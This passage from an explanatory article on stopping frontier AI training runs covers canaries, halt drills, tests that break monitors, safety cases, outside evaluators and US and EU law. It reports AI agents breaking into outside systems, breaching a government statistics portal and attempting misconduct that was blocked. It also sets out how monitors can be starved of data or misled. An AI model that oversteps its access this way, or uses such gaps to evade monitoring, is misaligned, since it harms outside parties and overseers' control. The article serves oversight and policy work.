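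A canary can catch some of what both monitors and searches miss. It is bait, such as a fake password in a place no agent has any reason to open, and using the password sets off an alarm. The alarm does not rely on interpreting the model's reasoning, so a persuasive chain of thought cannot prevent it, but the canary works only if the agent takes the bait.

### Halting a healthy run

Testing the stop path requires an actual halt, which a lab can carry out as a timed drill. Someone with authority orders a real run halted at an hour the people on call don't expect, and observers record when each part stops. If model output ends after 35 seconds, the last program in a sandbox after four minutes and the last weight update after eleven, the time to stop is eleven minutes. OpenAI's figure for Control Room covers only the time until model output ends, and CIOL notes that the company has not disclosed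 independent results on how the system performs under different conditions.

The laboratory should report its slowest drill as well as its average. If nineteen drills take one minute and the twentieth takes three hours, the average is about ten minutes, and readers can't tell from it that one drill took three hours. Drills also take little of a cluster's time. Twelve pauses of 20 minutes add up to four hours a year, or about 0.05 per cent, plus the time needed to resume. Managers may worry more about damaging the run, but staff will hesitate to stop a run in an emergency if it can't survive a planned pause.

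Drills also test people. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy's original version, welcomed its "safety drills" as a test of whether the company's culture would hold up in an emergency. OpenAI later gave the drills a lower priority. But the failure in September was partly human, because staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped. A rehearsal with the automatic stop deliberately disabled would have made the same staff face that decision with nothing at stake.

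Engineers should also break the monitor on purpose. The simplest test kills its process and checks that the run stops. Harder tests cut its network connection, withdraw its credentials, or withhold a tenth of the agents' actions from it while it still reports that it is working normally. Each failure needs its own test, because a watchdog that detects a crashed monitor may miss one that is running on incomplete data. Staff can run these tests while the agents work on harmless tasks, so that a failed safeguard puts nobody at risk.

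In October three American agencies recommended much of this. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes their ten practices for incidents during training and evaluation. ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the federal government's official term for AI.) The agencies advise operators to decide in advance what should trigger a shutdown, including monitor failure or tampering. Before restarting agents, operators should check that monitors, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. The agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems test the monitors by attacking them, but using AI systems only where an attack that went too far could not harm critical systems.

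### The safety case for a training run

Test results are more useful when they are tied to a claim. In a safety case, the laboratory states what it believes about a run, why, and which evidence that belief mainly depends on. In September OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in training. The technical part depends on three claims, roughly as follows.

| Claim about the run | Evidence under the guidelines | How the claim could fail |
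|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to misbehave | Reviewed training data, graders tuned to penalise exploits, alignment and worst-case tests | The tests leave out the situation that matters |
| It could not get out if it tried | Repeated attacks on the sandbox, the cluster and every service the model can reach | Nobody tries the route the model finds |
| Staff or software would notice and stop it | A sensitive live monitor, transcripts in write-once storage, an alert that pauses the run | The monitor is misled, or the pause fails |

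The Indian Express reports that write-once storage protects the evidence for all three, since neither an agent nor a hurried engineer can change a transcript afterwards. The guidelines recommend using checkpoints from frontier training runs to carry out the attacks on containment. This makes the attacker about as skilled as the model being contained, but it also means deliberately having a possibly misaligned model attack the barriers, so each exercise needs its own safety analysis.

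thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* summarises the main points of the operational part, which covers the people. Before the run, staff write down their dissents as a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must each approve. The case must show that staff can pause and roll back the run, and must list the remaining risks. A third part covers incidents, which staff trace to their root cause and later disclose.

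OpenAI wants such a safety case before any frontier RL run continues, which implies that a case can lapse during a run. It later required an approved case for every agent job in research. This is a good rule, but compliance proves only that someone approved a document. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The idea of applying safety cases to training predates these guidelines. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts training as development. In an early set of sketches, Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, but wanted a checkable argument that would ideally set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It expected a full case to run to hundreds of pages.

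Such a limit is hard to establish from test results. Suppose containment fails in one escape attempt in 100 and the monitor has caught all 50 planted cases. With only 50 cases tested, the monitor may still miss up to 6 per cent of attempts. If the two failures are independent, up to one attempt in about 1,700 could succeed unnoticed. A model that made ten thousand attempts in a run could then escape unnoticed about six times. To claim a much lower figure, the laboratory needs thousands of varied tests or good evidence that the model rarely tries to escape.

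The critics of safety cases include people who work on them professionally. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for rethinking the foundations of the method as AI researchers have used it. The paper defines a safety case in terms of a system that is acceptably safe to deploy, which fits a training run awkwardly because every update produces a slightly different system. A case approved at step 0 describes a model that no longer exists at step 5,000. The case therefore has to specify which observations would invalidate it, such as a rise in the share of episodes where the model recognises a test, and someone has to watch for them.

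A second criticism, made by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She argues that they should be asked to look for ways it could be unsafe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the plane's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who compiled it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. The written dissents in OpenAI's guidelines are a sensible answer to this problem, provided that the dissenters have no stake in the run finishing.

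The commentary on the Astra guidelines warns about "the enumeration pattern", in which a laboratory lists the dangers it can think of and treats the list as complete. In September, OpenAI's network controls failed through a route missing from its list. The commentary also recommends counting an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a barrier stops it, which would be an easy improvement. Blocked attempts are far more common than successful ones, so they give earlier warning. OpenAI had a blocked attempt on 9 July that nobody is known to have followed up.

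Sean Heelan, quoted in the same commentary, objects to the whole bargain. In his view, OpenAI assumes by default that its RL must go ahead and that it will try to keep incidents to a minimum, whereas outsiders expect a guarantee that training will not interfere with their systems at all. Laboratories cannot guarantee a model's character, but they are much closer to being able to offer a near-guarantee about its network access. A laboratory that cannot yet offer one has a strong reason to keep the training offline.

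### Reviewers from outside

A company that plants its own cases, runs its own drills and approves its own safety case can deceive itself at every step. It also tends to test for what it already expects. Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present" in the models that later broke into outside systems. Running the same tests more often would not have helped, because none was a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one but expects other gaps remain.

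Outside reviewers are useful mainly because they look for weaknesses in places where a lab's own staff do not. In their pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that the company's staff had not fixed, but the review ended before they checked the repairs. Reviewers can confirm a repair by repeating the attack, which takes far less work than finding it, so they should have the right to return.

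How much a review can establish depends on the terms of access. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. Both provisions matter because a company that picked the transcripts could unintentionally leave out the embarrassing ones.

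OpenAI's embedded evaluators work under tighter rules. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of the promise, because each assessor gets only the access its evaluation needs. That access may include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

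Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether hard testing can bring it out, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether it would be visible in their reasoning. Most of the reassuring answers would be claims that something did not happen, so the rule of three applies to them as well. If Apollo finds no subversion, it can put an upper limit on how common subversion is, and that limit depends on how much Apollo searched.

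Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm. These terms are decent for a pilot, but they are weakest on matters that leave few records, such as whether a responder felt free to stop a run.

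### What the law requires

American and European law deals more with documents and incident reports than with stopping a run. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. Its Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, comes closest to a rule on halting. Signatories commit to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, based on criteria they set themselves. The Code sets no maximum time for stopping a run, and it is doubtful how far it applies to a research model that the company never intends to release.

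California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not clearly qualify.

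The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's response to both the Californian law and the European Code, defines catastrophe as harm such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Its most relevant commitment is to record why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This record is the most important part of a safety case for a training run, but the framework does not require a halt if those conditions arise.

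New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours. By comparison, OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that the company's agents had breached a statistics portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, though neither American law would have governed that notice. Illinois' SB 315 relies on audits, which could make a real difference to training if the auditors see drill records and dismissed alerts, but very little if they only compare a company's policies with its framework.

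In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training a covered model, to be able to promptly and completely shut down the model, its training, and every derivative under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A court could still order a halt in a particular case. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt development of ChatGPT until outsiders have approved its guardrails, although some observers doubt that the suit will survive a First Amendment challenge.

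In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators fulfil it. The three agencies' incident practices are also voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

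Legislators who wanted to go further could start with the agencies' check before a restart. A law could require a developer to show, before it begins or resumes a frontier run, that in a recent drill its monitors raised an alert and training stopped within a stated time. An inspector could verify this without judging how dangerous the model is.
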